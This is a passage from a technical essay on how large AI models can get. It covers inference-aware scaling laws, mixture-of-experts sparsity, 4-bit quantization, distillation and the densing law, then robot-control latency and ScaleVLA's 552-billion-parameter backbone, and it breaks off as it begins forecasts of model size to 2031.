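Reasoning models and agents greatly increase the number of tokens served. NVIDIA, which benefits from high demand, says agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. The next table applies the same condition to a much larger model, using the refitted Chinchilla constants. The first row is the compute-optimal model for $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the other rows are models that reach the same loss.

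| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | – |
| 100 trillion | 0.50 trillion | 42 trillion | 25% |
| 1,500 trillion | 0.28 trillion | 182 trillion | 63% |

Serving 100 trillion tokens halves the best size, but serving 1,500 trillion cuts it by only a further 44%. Under the formula, a model with fewer than 0.15 trillion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of data. Even the 1,500 trillion tokens in the last row are a realistic amount of use for a popular model. Google reports, in figures cited by Epoch AI, that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services and models, or 1,500 trillion in about two weeks.

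The model in the last row is probably too small. It would need 12 times as much training data as Llama 3 had, and a developer who can't find that much good text needs more parameters. The formula also overestimates the benefit of extra data at extreme ratios of data to parameters, although one of the 47 models that Sardana's team trained was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

The assumption that every served token takes $2N$ FLOP also fails for agents, because much of what an agent reads is history already in the key-value cache. Reusing that history takes memory and bandwidth but little new arithmetic. In an example from Epoch AI, an agent sends Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a request with 100,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new input tokens, and gets 1,000 output tokens back. At list prices, the cached tokens cost 5 cents and the output costs 2.5 cents. Counting the cached tokens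 at the full $2N$ would greatly exaggerate the savings from a smaller model.

Long histories are also expensive because the model's cache grows with the length of the input. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each input had 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. That is a 40-fold drop for inputs 16 times as long. A developer building for agents may therefore save more by shrinking the cache than by removing parameters.

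## Architectures that get more from the same hardware

Moonshot has reduced the computing resources that attention needs in both of its recent model generations. Kimi K2 largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open-weight model, but has 64 attention heads (copies of the attention step that run side by side) instead of 128. In the tests described in *Kimi K2*, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but it would have raised the compute for running the model with 128,000 tokens of input by 83%.

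Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a key-value cache that grows with it, so only the other 24 layers need more memory as the text gets longer. A smaller cache leaves room for more parameters on the same hardware.

### How a mixture of experts handles a token

A mixture of experts chooses its experts separately for each token in each layer. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe a typical version. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, $x$, and the layer then takes four steps:

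1. The router, a small matrix with one row for each expert, multiplies $x$ by every row to get a score for every expert.
2. The router adds a correction to each score. During training, the software raises this correction for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. Without it, a few experts could take most of the tokens while the rest learned little.
3. The router picks the $K$ experts with the highest corrected scores.
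4. The chosen experts process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs $f_i(x)$. The weight $g_i(x)$ is each expert's share of the chosen experts' original scores:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each of 60 layers, and each token uses eight of them plus a shared one. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. Together the experts hold just over 1 trillion parameters, of which one token uses about 24 billion. Adding one more expert to every layer would add 2.6 billion stored parameters but require only one more router score per layer for each token, so the total can grow while the compute per token stays almost the same. A dense model as large as Kimi K3 would need 27 times as much arithmetic per token as K3 does.

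*LatentMoE* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that developers should judge mixture-of-experts models by accuracy per parameter as well as accuracy per FLOP, because every parameter takes up memory and bandwidth. Kimi K3 uses a version of the paper's design. It shrinks each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. This halves the size of each expert, so the same memory holds twice as many, and it also halves the data the chips exchange.

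### How much the extra parameters help

At Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, extended the Chinchilla formula to mixtures of experts:

$$L(N,D,S) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} + \frac{F}{(1-S)^{\delta}N^{\gamma}}$$

$N$ is now the total parameter count. $S$ is the sparsity, the share of the model that is inactive for each token, so $1-S$ is the active share. The last two terms describe how the loss depends on the active share, and the final term lets that effect change with model size.

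Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fitted a version of this law to about 150 training runs with up to 79 billion total parameters. They added a factor for the size of each expert, because splitting the same parameters into smaller experts lowered the loss. In the actual runs, the loss stopped falling once experts were about a quarter of the standard width.

The next table shows the losses their constants predict for models with 15 billion active parameters, 1.4 trillion training tokens and quarter-width experts. All four models take the same compute to train. The larger ones are well outside the range of the fit, so the trend is more reliable than the exact losses.

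| Total parameters | Active share | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 20% | 1.427 |
| 150 billion | 10% | 1.406 |
| 300 billion | 5% | 1.391 |
| 750 billion | 2% | 1.379 |

The first doubling of total parameters lowers the loss by 0.021 and the second by 0.015. Going from 75 to 750 billion parameters lowers the loss about as much as training the smallest model on 2.5 times as many tokens. Using ten times the memory therefore saves about 60% of the training compute needed to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile only for a developer with spare memory.

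Moonshot measured a similar saving before it built K2. Using one expert in 48 instead of one in 8 cut the training compute needed for a given loss by 41%. Models that used one in 64 did better still, but Moonshot chose one in 48 because sparser models make the infrastructure more complex.

### Is there a best degree of sparsity?

When training compute is the only constraint, nobody has found an optimal level of sparsity. Abnar's and Sarkar's teams both saw the loss keep falling up to the sparsest models they studied, which in Sarkar's case left 98.5% of the parameters inactive. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell.

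The two fits give different predictions beyond that range. Abnar's $\lambda$ is negative, so its term shrinks as the active share falls, while Sarkar's is positive, so its term grows. The teams define sparsity slightly differently, and Sarkar's data can't determine $\lambda$ separately from several other constants. Neither law is therefore a reliable way to find the point where extra sparsity stops helping.

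A limit on memory changes the answer. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters, sending each token to a single expert. They used their fitted law to find the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory, with parameters stored at 16 bits each:

| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
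| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

When memory limits the total number of parameters and compute is plentiful, it makes sense to use every parameter on every token. Abnar and colleagues describe the same trend in their analysis, but their closing summary states the opposite.

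A mixture-of-experts model can still outperform a dense model when memory is limited. Ludziejewski's team trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters using the same amount of compute, and those with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one. They also needed 36% and 61% less compute per token to run, respectively. The exact entries in the table are doubtful, though, because for $10^{22}$ FLOP the scaling law recommends a dense model with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule.

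Training hardware also limits how sparse a model should be. In a very sparse model, tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and each expert processes only a few tokens at once. Sarkar and colleagues combined their scaling law with a model of chip speeds and estimated that on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, the sparsest design they considered took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. After accounting for this slowdown, they found that the best sparsity was between 91.5% and 96.3% for clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and did not rise steadily with the budget.

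They also trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters. For much of the run, a model with 126 billion parameters had a lower loss than the largest one at equal FLOP. The largest used the chips more efficiently, so its loss became the lower of the two much sooner when they compared the models by hardware time. This supports choosing a design by hardware time, but it does not confirm the best range for sparsity, because the two models also had experts of different sizes.

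Released models are close to the top of that range. The inactive share is 95.3% in Mistral Large 4, 96.3% in Kimi K3 and 96.9% in both Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Only DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at 97% to 99%, is clearly beyond it.

K3 uses a smaller fraction of its experts than K2 did, but a slightly larger fraction of its parameters. From K2 to K3, total parameters grew 2.7-fold and active parameters grew 3.2-fold, so greater sparsity doesn't explain K3's size. If developers keep sparsity near its present level, total parameters can grow only about as fast as the number of active parameters their budgets allow.

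Models may become even sparser. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model, trained on 512 B200 chips, whose developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping 33 billion parameters active. Very sparse models may also perform better than current results suggest. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the usual rules for choosing the learning rate and batch size work poorly when as little as 1/64 of a model is active. Bad settings could therefore hide some of the benefit of sparsity, just as bad settings affected the results for Kaplan's small models.

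### What sparse models do less well

Total parameters matter more than active ones for most scores. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the total alone explained 93% of the variation in performance, compared with 64% for the active count alone. But Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same pretraining loss. They suspect that reading comprehension needs more computation per token. Step-by-step reasoning helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with similar active counts, so extra tokens may make up for some of the missing parameters.

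Scarce data is a bigger concern for a generalist. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense models and mixtures of experts on repeated text, with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. At the smallest size, dense models could train on the same data about eight times before getting noticeably worse, compared with four times for mixtures of experts. Mixtures of experts still performed better than dense models up to 16 passes, but worse from 32. The harm from repetition depended on the total parameter count, so even parameters that add almost no compute made memorization easier.

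If control data behaves like text, a mixture-of-experts version of Gato could have done worse than the dense one on Atari, where training repeated the data about 40 times.

Some methods partly offset the harm from repeating data. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let mixtures of experts beat dense models even after 64 passes over the same data, though no method matched fresh data. Mixing in fresh web text reduced the damage from repeated academic papers, but not from repeated code. Jha and colleagues think the fresh data has to resemble the repeated data to help, which would make web text a poor remedy for repeated robot recordings.

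A mixture of experts makes larger total model sizes feasible wherever memory is plentiful. It needs fewer active parameters than a dense model to reach a given loss, but usually more parameters in total.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter and can store them in 8 or 4:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for Kimi K3's parameters | Parameters that fit in half of a GB200 rack's memory |
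|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 3.4 trillion |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 6.7 trillion |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 13.4 trillion |

Using fewer bits per weight also reduces the data read for each token. On a single chip limited by memory bandwidth, going from 16 to 4 bits allows a model four times as large at the same speed. For a dense model spread over many chips, where communication between chips also affects speed, Erdil's rule gives a factor of about 2.5.

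Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round each parameter. K3 uses a format called MXFP4, in which each group of 32 parameters shares a scale. Each parameter equals the scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the scale is 1/128, a parameter of 0.020 becomes 3/128, or 0.023. The shared scales add about 6% to the memory in the table.

Rounding a model's parameters after training introduces errors that the training could not account for. In quantization-aware training, the model calculates with rounded parameters during training, so it can adjust for the errors. Moonshot AI trained K3 this way from the start of fine-tuning. The company describes 4-bit storage in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a reasoning version of K2, as lossless and says that it doubled the model's speed.

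Tanishq Kumar and colleagues fitted scaling laws for precision in 2024, using several hundred small language models. A model trained with $P$ bits per parameter behaved like a full-precision model with fewer parameters,

$$N_{eff} = N\left(1-e^{-P/\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a fitted constant. Halving the bits always leaves more than half of the effective parameters. Since it also doubles the number that fit in memory, the law favours fewer bits whenever memory is the only limit.

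Rounding after training followed a different law. The added loss was proportional to

$$\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\,e^{-P/c}$$

with fitted constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. It grows with the number of training tokens and falls with model size, so rounding does most harm to small models trained for a very long time. Those are the models that developers prefer when they expect heavy use. Kumar's models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a trillion-parameter model is uncertain. Moonshot's experience suggests that training with rounded parameters avoids most of it at 4 bits.

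Going below 4 bits per parameter would probably gain little more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that networks store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a parameter stored in 2 bits can't hold more than 2 bits of information. Developers have already used most of the fourfold saving from 16 to 4 bits, and they can't repeat it. Low precision raises the feasible total size, but it may slightly increase the number of parameters needed for the same quality.

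### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token, which also tells the student which wrong answers were nearly right. The student minimizes

$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$.

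Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple published a scaling law for distillation in 2025. It has the form

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses, $N_S$ is the student's size, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student learns from. The factor $g$ depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training. A better teacher helps until the gap in ability becomes too wide, and then the student gets worse.

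Distillation saved compute when the teacher already existed or could train several students. Training a teacher for a single student usually took more compute than training the student on ordinary text. With enough data and compute, ordinary training matched distillation.

Distillation reduces the size needed for the model people use, but it doesn't change how large a model the hardware can run. It also gives developers a reason to build larger models than they sell. Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters, partly from Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that Meta announced in April 2025 but did not release with Maverick. The larger model, called the teacher, can run overnight in large batches, so the speed users expect does not limit its size. The largest models in use may therefore be larger than any that have been released.

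In distillation, the teacher model doesn't have to be larger than the student. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists, each for a particular domain and amount of reasoning, and then distilled them into K3. Gato learned from separate expert agents in much the same way.

### The densing law and the limits of compression

Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed the densing law in 2024. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the model's actual parameter count. The highest density among open models rose exponentially. Li gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months, so the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in that time.

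That rate is hard to extend over several years. It would cut the required parameter count about 11-fold in one year and 1,200-fold in three, so a model with under 60 million parameters in 2026 would match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. In Li's own example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on the MMLU exam, which is a tenfold reduction in three years, or a halving about every 11 months.

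DeepSeek's recent models fit the faster rate. Five months after V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash roughly matched its exam scores with a third to a half of the total parameters, depending on whether V4.1-Flash's separate memory is counted. That implies the required size halves every three to five months, but this is only one pair of models. The size needed for a given exam score has fallen quickly, as the densing law describes, but the rate depends heavily on which models and tests are compared.

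Recall of rare facts has not improved at the same rate. Li compared 100 open-weight models with known release dates. A doubling of density every 3.5 months should have raised the share of correct answers among models of the same size by about 0.013 a month, based on how scores on his test rise with size. The measured change was 0.0013 a month, and the margin of error included zero.

Smaller models have replaced larger ones for reasoning much faster than for knowledge. Li argues that this is because better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. Developers' choices may also contribute, since they have more reason to fill a small model's training data with code and mathematics than with the founding dates of obscure universities. A model that can search the web needs fewer stored facts, but it has to know enough to search for the right thing.

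Developers can use better methods to make a model smaller or to make a model of the same size more capable. Moonshot AI estimated that changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, but it still made K3 much larger.

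## Running a large model fast enough to control a robot

Delays matter more in robot control than in a chatbot, because a robot arm either keeps moving or stands still while the model computes its next command. At 20 commands a second, a model that outputs one command per run has 50 milliseconds (ms) for each run. Gato, with 1.2 billion parameters, missed this deadline by about 10 ms, and DeepMind expected better hardware and architectures to allow larger agents. Robotics teams have since also relaxed the deadline by changing how many commands each run produces and when the run starts.

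The model's computation is only part of the delay. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) also counts the time to capture the camera image, send it over the network and deliver the command to the robot, and notes that the total varies from moment to moment. Robots running *RT-1* (2022), a model with just 35 million parameters, waited 280 ms between each observation and the resulting action. This was the longest total delay observed across all the components, and using it every time kept the commands evenly spaced.

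### Action chunks

An action chunk gives the model more time because one run produces several commands. If the robot executes $s$ commands from each chunk at $f$ commands a second, the model has to run only once every $s/f$ seconds. Eight commands at 20 a second last 400 ms, which is eight times Gato's time limit.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot executes its eight commands, sends new camera images and then still has to wait for the next chunk. If a run takes 200 ms, the robot is idle a third of the time. The pauses also make its motion unlike the smooth demonstrations it learned from.

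To avoid the pauses, the model can compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the conditions for this. Let $H$ be the number of commands in a chunk and $d$ the number of control steps that pass during one run. The robot never has to stop if

$$d \le s \le H - d$$

The first inequality means that the next chunk is ready before the robot needs it. The second is needed because the first $d$ commands of a new chunk are already out of date when it arrives. A run of the model can therefore take up to half the time the robot takes to carry out a chunk. Physical Intelligence's robot model π0 has about 3 billion parameters and produces chunks of 50 commands for a robot that carries out 50 a second. Each run can last up to 500 ms, compared with 20 ms if it produced only one command.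 On an RTX 4090 graphics card, π0 needs 46 ms just to process the images and instruction, so it could not keep up if it produced one command per run.

Longer chunks take little extra time if the network produces all the commands together. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated that going from 50 to 250 commands would lengthen a run of π0 by only 11% on NVIDIA's B100, a data-centre chip. A model that wrote each number as a separate token would need 700 passes to produce 50 commands for a two-armed robot with 14 controls. By the same calculation, that would take 328 ms, compared with 3.2 ms for π0.

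Consecutive chunks can also conflict. For example, one chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the next may take it underneath. Switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them may send it into the obstacle. Black and colleagues solve this by making each new chunk partly match the old one. With 16 commands per chunk, a delay of four steps and five commands executed from each chunk, the method fixes the first four commands to those the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready. It pulls the next seven towards the old plan, less strongly for later commands, and leaves the last five free. A robot using this method could light a match despite delays of over 300 ms, and it completed the same movements 20% faster than one that paused between chunks.

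Chunks don't make the robot react faster, however. If the model takes 200 ms to run and the robot then follows the chunk for 400 ms, the last command is based on an image that is 600 ms old. That delay is fine for folding a towel but not for catching a falling cup. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) also distinguishes supplying commands without a break from responding quickly to change. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that these delays will grow as robot models get larger and move to remote computers.

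### Two networks at two speeds

Another design runs a large network a few times a second to interpret the scene, while a small network uses the large network's latest output and fresh images to produce commands. LessWrong commenters suggested a similar design for Gato.

Jiang and colleagues estimated how much more often π0 could run its action network on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a chip built into robots, if it ran its backbone less often. The backbone takes 20.3 ms per run, and the image encoder and action network together take 32.3 ms, so all three can run in sequence 19 times a second. Running the backbone only five times a second uses about a tenth of the chip's time, which leaves enough for the image encoder and action network to run 27.8 times a second.

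The two-speed design's advantage grows with the size of the backbone. A backbone with four times the parameters would take roughly four times as long to run, which would slow the sequential design to 9 runs a second and the two-speed design to 18. These figures are calculations because Jiang's team knew of no widely used open model of this kind to test. Black and colleagues point out that the fast network has to stay small and that the two-speed design needs its own training method.

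### Sizes and speeds since RT-2

Google DeepMind ran a robot model far larger than Gato by moving it off the robot. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that already understood images and text and fine-tuned them to write robot commands as short strings of numbers. The largest had 55 billion parameters, too many for the computers normally used to control robots, so the team ran it on a cluster of Google's TPU chips and sent its commands over the network. The model produced one to three commands a second.

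Later developers mostly chose smaller models and higher speeds. The next table includes three measurements on an A100 chip from *DiT4DiT* (2026), which counts only the parameters adjusted during robot training.

| System | Parameters | Hardware | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 1.2 billion | RTX 3090 | 17 |
| RT-2, large | 55 billion | cloud TPUs | 1 to 3 |
| RT-2, small | 5 billion | cloud TPUs | about 5 |
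| OpenVLA, tuned for speed | 7 billion | A100 | 3 |
| π0, tuned for speed | about 3 billion | RTX 4090 | 27 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.7 billion (trainable) | A100 | 13 |
| Qwen3DiT | 2.3 billion (trainable) | A100 | 9 |
| DiT4DiT | 2.2 billion (trainable) | A100 | 6 |
| ScaleVLA | 552 billion | four H200s | 4.6 |

Parameter count does not predict speed well here. Of the three models on the same chip, the one with the most trainable parameters is the fastest. DiT4DiT is slow because its backbone is a video generator.

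### A 552-billion-parameter backbone

*ScaleVLA* (November 2026) pairs the largest backbone in the table, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model V4.1-Flash, with an action network trained from scratch. The researchers, several of them at the robotics company Galbot, kept the backbone frozen, so robot training changed only the action network. They then swapped in five smaller backbones, keeping the action network, starting values and demonstrations the same.

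They tested the models on four sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO has tabletop tasks, LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings without retraining the model, RoboCasa is set in unfamiliar kitchens, and DexJoCo requires two robot hands to work together. The table gives success rates for the first three.

| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 30 demonstrations per task | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | Time per chunk |
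|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 22.4% | 45.2% | 117 ms |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% | 42.8% | 115 ms |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 25.6% | 45.6% | 125 ms |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 43.3% | 143 ms |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | – | – | 141 ms |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 30.7% | 54.9% | 216 ms |

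The largest backbone was the slowest but had the highest success rate in all four of these tests. It also led on DexJoCo, where it averaged 42.1% with randomized objects, against 38.1% for the next best. Its lead on RoboCasa is too big to be luck in the tests, since each figure averages 1,200 attempts, but the team trained each model only once.

It is less clear that size caused the lead. Within the Qwen family, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters lowered success on LIBERO-PRO by 6.5 points and on RoboCasa with 100 demonstrations by about 2 points. Within the Cosmos family, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one on LIBERO-PRO. The big improvement came only with DeepSeek's model, which has a different architecture and training history. It also received 568 input tokens per observation, compared with 212 for the others, so its input may have represented the scene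 in finer detail.

The experiments with few demonstrations also slightly overstate the large backbone's advantage. With five demonstrations per task on one part of LIBERO, the large backbone succeeded 77% of the time and the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model 39%, after equal training. When the team trained the Cosmos model eight times longer on the same demonstrations, it reached 70%. The large backbone's features were much quicker to learn from, but longer training closed most of the gap in final performance.

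The team also tested three backbones on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The third came from π0.5, π0's successor, and had already been trained on a lot of robot data.

| Backbone | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions | Time per chunk | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 311 ms | 147 s |
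| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 262 ms | 132 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 384 ms | 114 s |

The robot finished soonest with the slowest backbone because it spent less time aligning and inserting the plug. But nine successes against four is a small sample. If the two backbones were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). DeepSeek's backbone and π0.5 differed by only one trial in each setting, so a much smaller backbone with prior training on robot data did about as well as DeepSeek's.

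As with Xiaomi's models, prediction error was a poor guide to success. The 2-billion-parameter model and ScaleVLA had almost identical errors, 0.0095 and 0.0094.

### How ScaleVLA runs in 216 milliseconds

ScaleVLA's backbone is fast for its size because it runs only part of V4.1-Flash, which has 20 layers for reading its input and 20 for writing an answer. ScaleVLA uses the output of the first 20 and never generates text, so roughly half of the model's 552 billion parameters play no part in controlling the robot. DeepSeek gives the active count for input tokens as 8 billion parameters. The smaller backbones are also cut, at a little over half their depth, so this doesn't favour the large one in the comparison of success rates.

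Comparing 216 ms with 115 ms understates how much more computing time the larger model needs. The action network takes about 70 ms with every backbone, and the 2-billion-parameter backbone takes 45 ms on an H200. Jiang and colleagues calculated that π0's similarly sized backbone could run in about 3 ms on the older H100. Their figure is a theoretical limit, but the gap suggests that most of the small model's time is software overhead that better programming could remove. Better software would speed up ScaleVLA too, but probably by a smaller factor. ScaleVLA also uses four chips instead of one, so each chunk takes about 7.5 times as much chip time.

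Even so, ScaleVLA is fast enough to compute each chunk of commands before the robot finishes the previous one. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of eight lasts 400 ms. That is longer than the 216 ms delay measured with recorded RoboCasa images and just longer than the 384 ms delay on the real robot. The robot would have to compute the next chunk while moving, which the researchers describe only for DexJoCo. If it stopped to wait for each chunk, it would stand still for 35% of the time with the 216 ms delay and almost half the time with the 384 ms delay.

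### A language model as the controller

A general-purpose language model can also write robot commands itself, without an action network. Galbot (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. The model received camera images and the robot's state, wrote target positions as numbers, and saw the result before choosing its next command.

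On ten simulated tasks with a single arm, mostly picking up the right object and putting it somewhere, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 18. On ten harder tasks with two arms, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials. It did worst when contact had to change continuously. When keeping a cylinder turning in a robot hand, it held the target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a small network trained for that task.

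In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to plan the steps of a simulated walking robot. Planning 30 seconds of motion took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, a total of 2 hours and 46 minutes, which is about 330 times too slow for real-time control. Galbot paused the simulation during every call, which nobody can do with a real robot. A network built for this kind of planning took about 0.08 seconds per plan and reached the goal, which GPT-6 Astra did not.

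Much of the difference in speed comes from the time it takes to write output tokens. Each walking plan contained 1,625 numbers. At 100 tokens a second and one token per number, a language model would need about 16 seconds to write out a plan, not counting reasoning. ScaleVLA processes its input in one pass and writes no tokens. GPT-6 Astra's size is secret, but even a smaller model would miss a deadline of 50 or even 400 ms if it generated as much reasoning.

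Galbot also let GPT-6 Astra supervise π0.5 by accepting or correcting its proposed motions. On the two-armed tasks, success rose from 26% to 48%, and π0.5 supplied 86% of the executed steps. But GPT-6 Astra still had to review the proposals, and the 50 trials used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion without π0.5. Most of these tokens were cached input.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar delays. GPT-6 Astra took 7.8 minutes per attempt on a set of LIBERO tasks and 28 minutes on another benchmark, at least about nine times as long as trained robot models. On real robots, it succeeded 40% of the time, and some attempts took about 20 minutes. A model this slow could plan a task or correct a mistake, but it needs a faster controller to handle anything that moves on its own.

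### Chips on the robot and chips elsewhere

The chips that robots carry have plenty of memory but read it slowly. Jetson Thor holds 128 GB, more than five times as much as an RTX 4090, but reads only 270 GB per second. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 and the B100 about 8,000. Jiang and colleagues estimated how often each chip could run π0 and three imaginary enlargements of it:

| Parameters | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
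|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19 per second | 32 | 314 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 74 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | does not fit | 40 |
| 81.3 billion | does not fit | does not fit | 9.6 |

These are upper limits. When other researchers carefully tuned π0 for the RTX 4090, it reached 73% to 83% of the calculated speed.

A remote chip is usually faster than one on the robot, even after the network delay. Jetson Thor needs 53 ms for one run of π0. By the same calculations, a B100 returns the answer in 8 ms over Wi-Fi 7, 28 ms over 5G and 73 ms over 4G. The 4G figure rises to 273 ms if the data centre is distant. The network delay matters less for bigger models. The 81-billion-parameter model takes 104 ms on a B100, and a 5G connection would add only about 25 ms.

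Splitting one model between the robot and a server rarely helps. If the server runs the backbone and the robot runs the action network, the server has to send the robot the backbone's key-value cache for every run. Sending it takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. A two-speed robot could receive the cache less often, but its fast network would then work from an older interpretation of the scene.

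Several robots can also share the cost of a server. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) batches requests from different robots on a data-centre chip. Adding a robot to the batch lengthens each run less with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 than with π0.5, whose speed is limited more by arithmetic.

Losing the connection is worse than having a slow one. Jiang's team models the network as a fixed delay plus a transfer time, which doesn't account for dropouts. A robot with a full chunk of 16 commands, executed at 20 a second, can continue for at most 0.8 seconds before it needs another source of commands. A fixed arm can stop at that point, but a walking robot has to keep its balance, so it needs an onboard controller however good the remote model is.

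### How far has Gato's limit moved?

The next table uses the run times above to roughly estimate the largest dense model that each chip could run fast enough to control a robot. It assumes 80% of the calculated speed, 16 bits per parameter and no camera or network delay. The last column also assumes that the robot executes eight commands per chunk and that the model computes the next chunk while the robot moves.

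| Chip | One command per run (50 ms) | Eight commands per run (400 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | about 2 billion | about 11 billion |
| RTX 4090 | about 3 billion | under 12 billion, limited by memory |
| B100 | about 29 billion | under 96 billion, limited by memory |

Better hardware has raised the limit on model size, as DeepMind predicted. Within Gato's original deadline, a gaming card can now run a model with nearly three times as many parameters, and a data-centre chip can run one with about 25 times as many. For a robot that carries its own computer, generating actions in chunks has helped more than the better chip. Chunking raises the limit about fivefold, to a size close to the largest version of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which has 10.5 billion parameters.

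ScaleVLA reached 552 billion parameters by adding a mixture of experts and three more chips. It has 470 times as many parameters as Gato but uses only about seven times as many per input token. It is also a different kind of agent, because control data was used to train all of Gato's parameters but none of those in ScaleVLA's backbone.

The larger sizes only work for robots that can act on slightly old information. If a robot has to respond to something within 50 ms, chunks don't help, and an onboard model can be at most about twice the size of Gato.

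## Forecasts of model size to 2031

Models that run in data centres have much looser limits than models that control robots. The most detailed forecast of their future size is Vladimir Nesov's *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov expects the largest models to have about 10 trillion total parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have 2.8 trillion.

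### Five steps to a parameter count

The 2028 figure shows how the method works.

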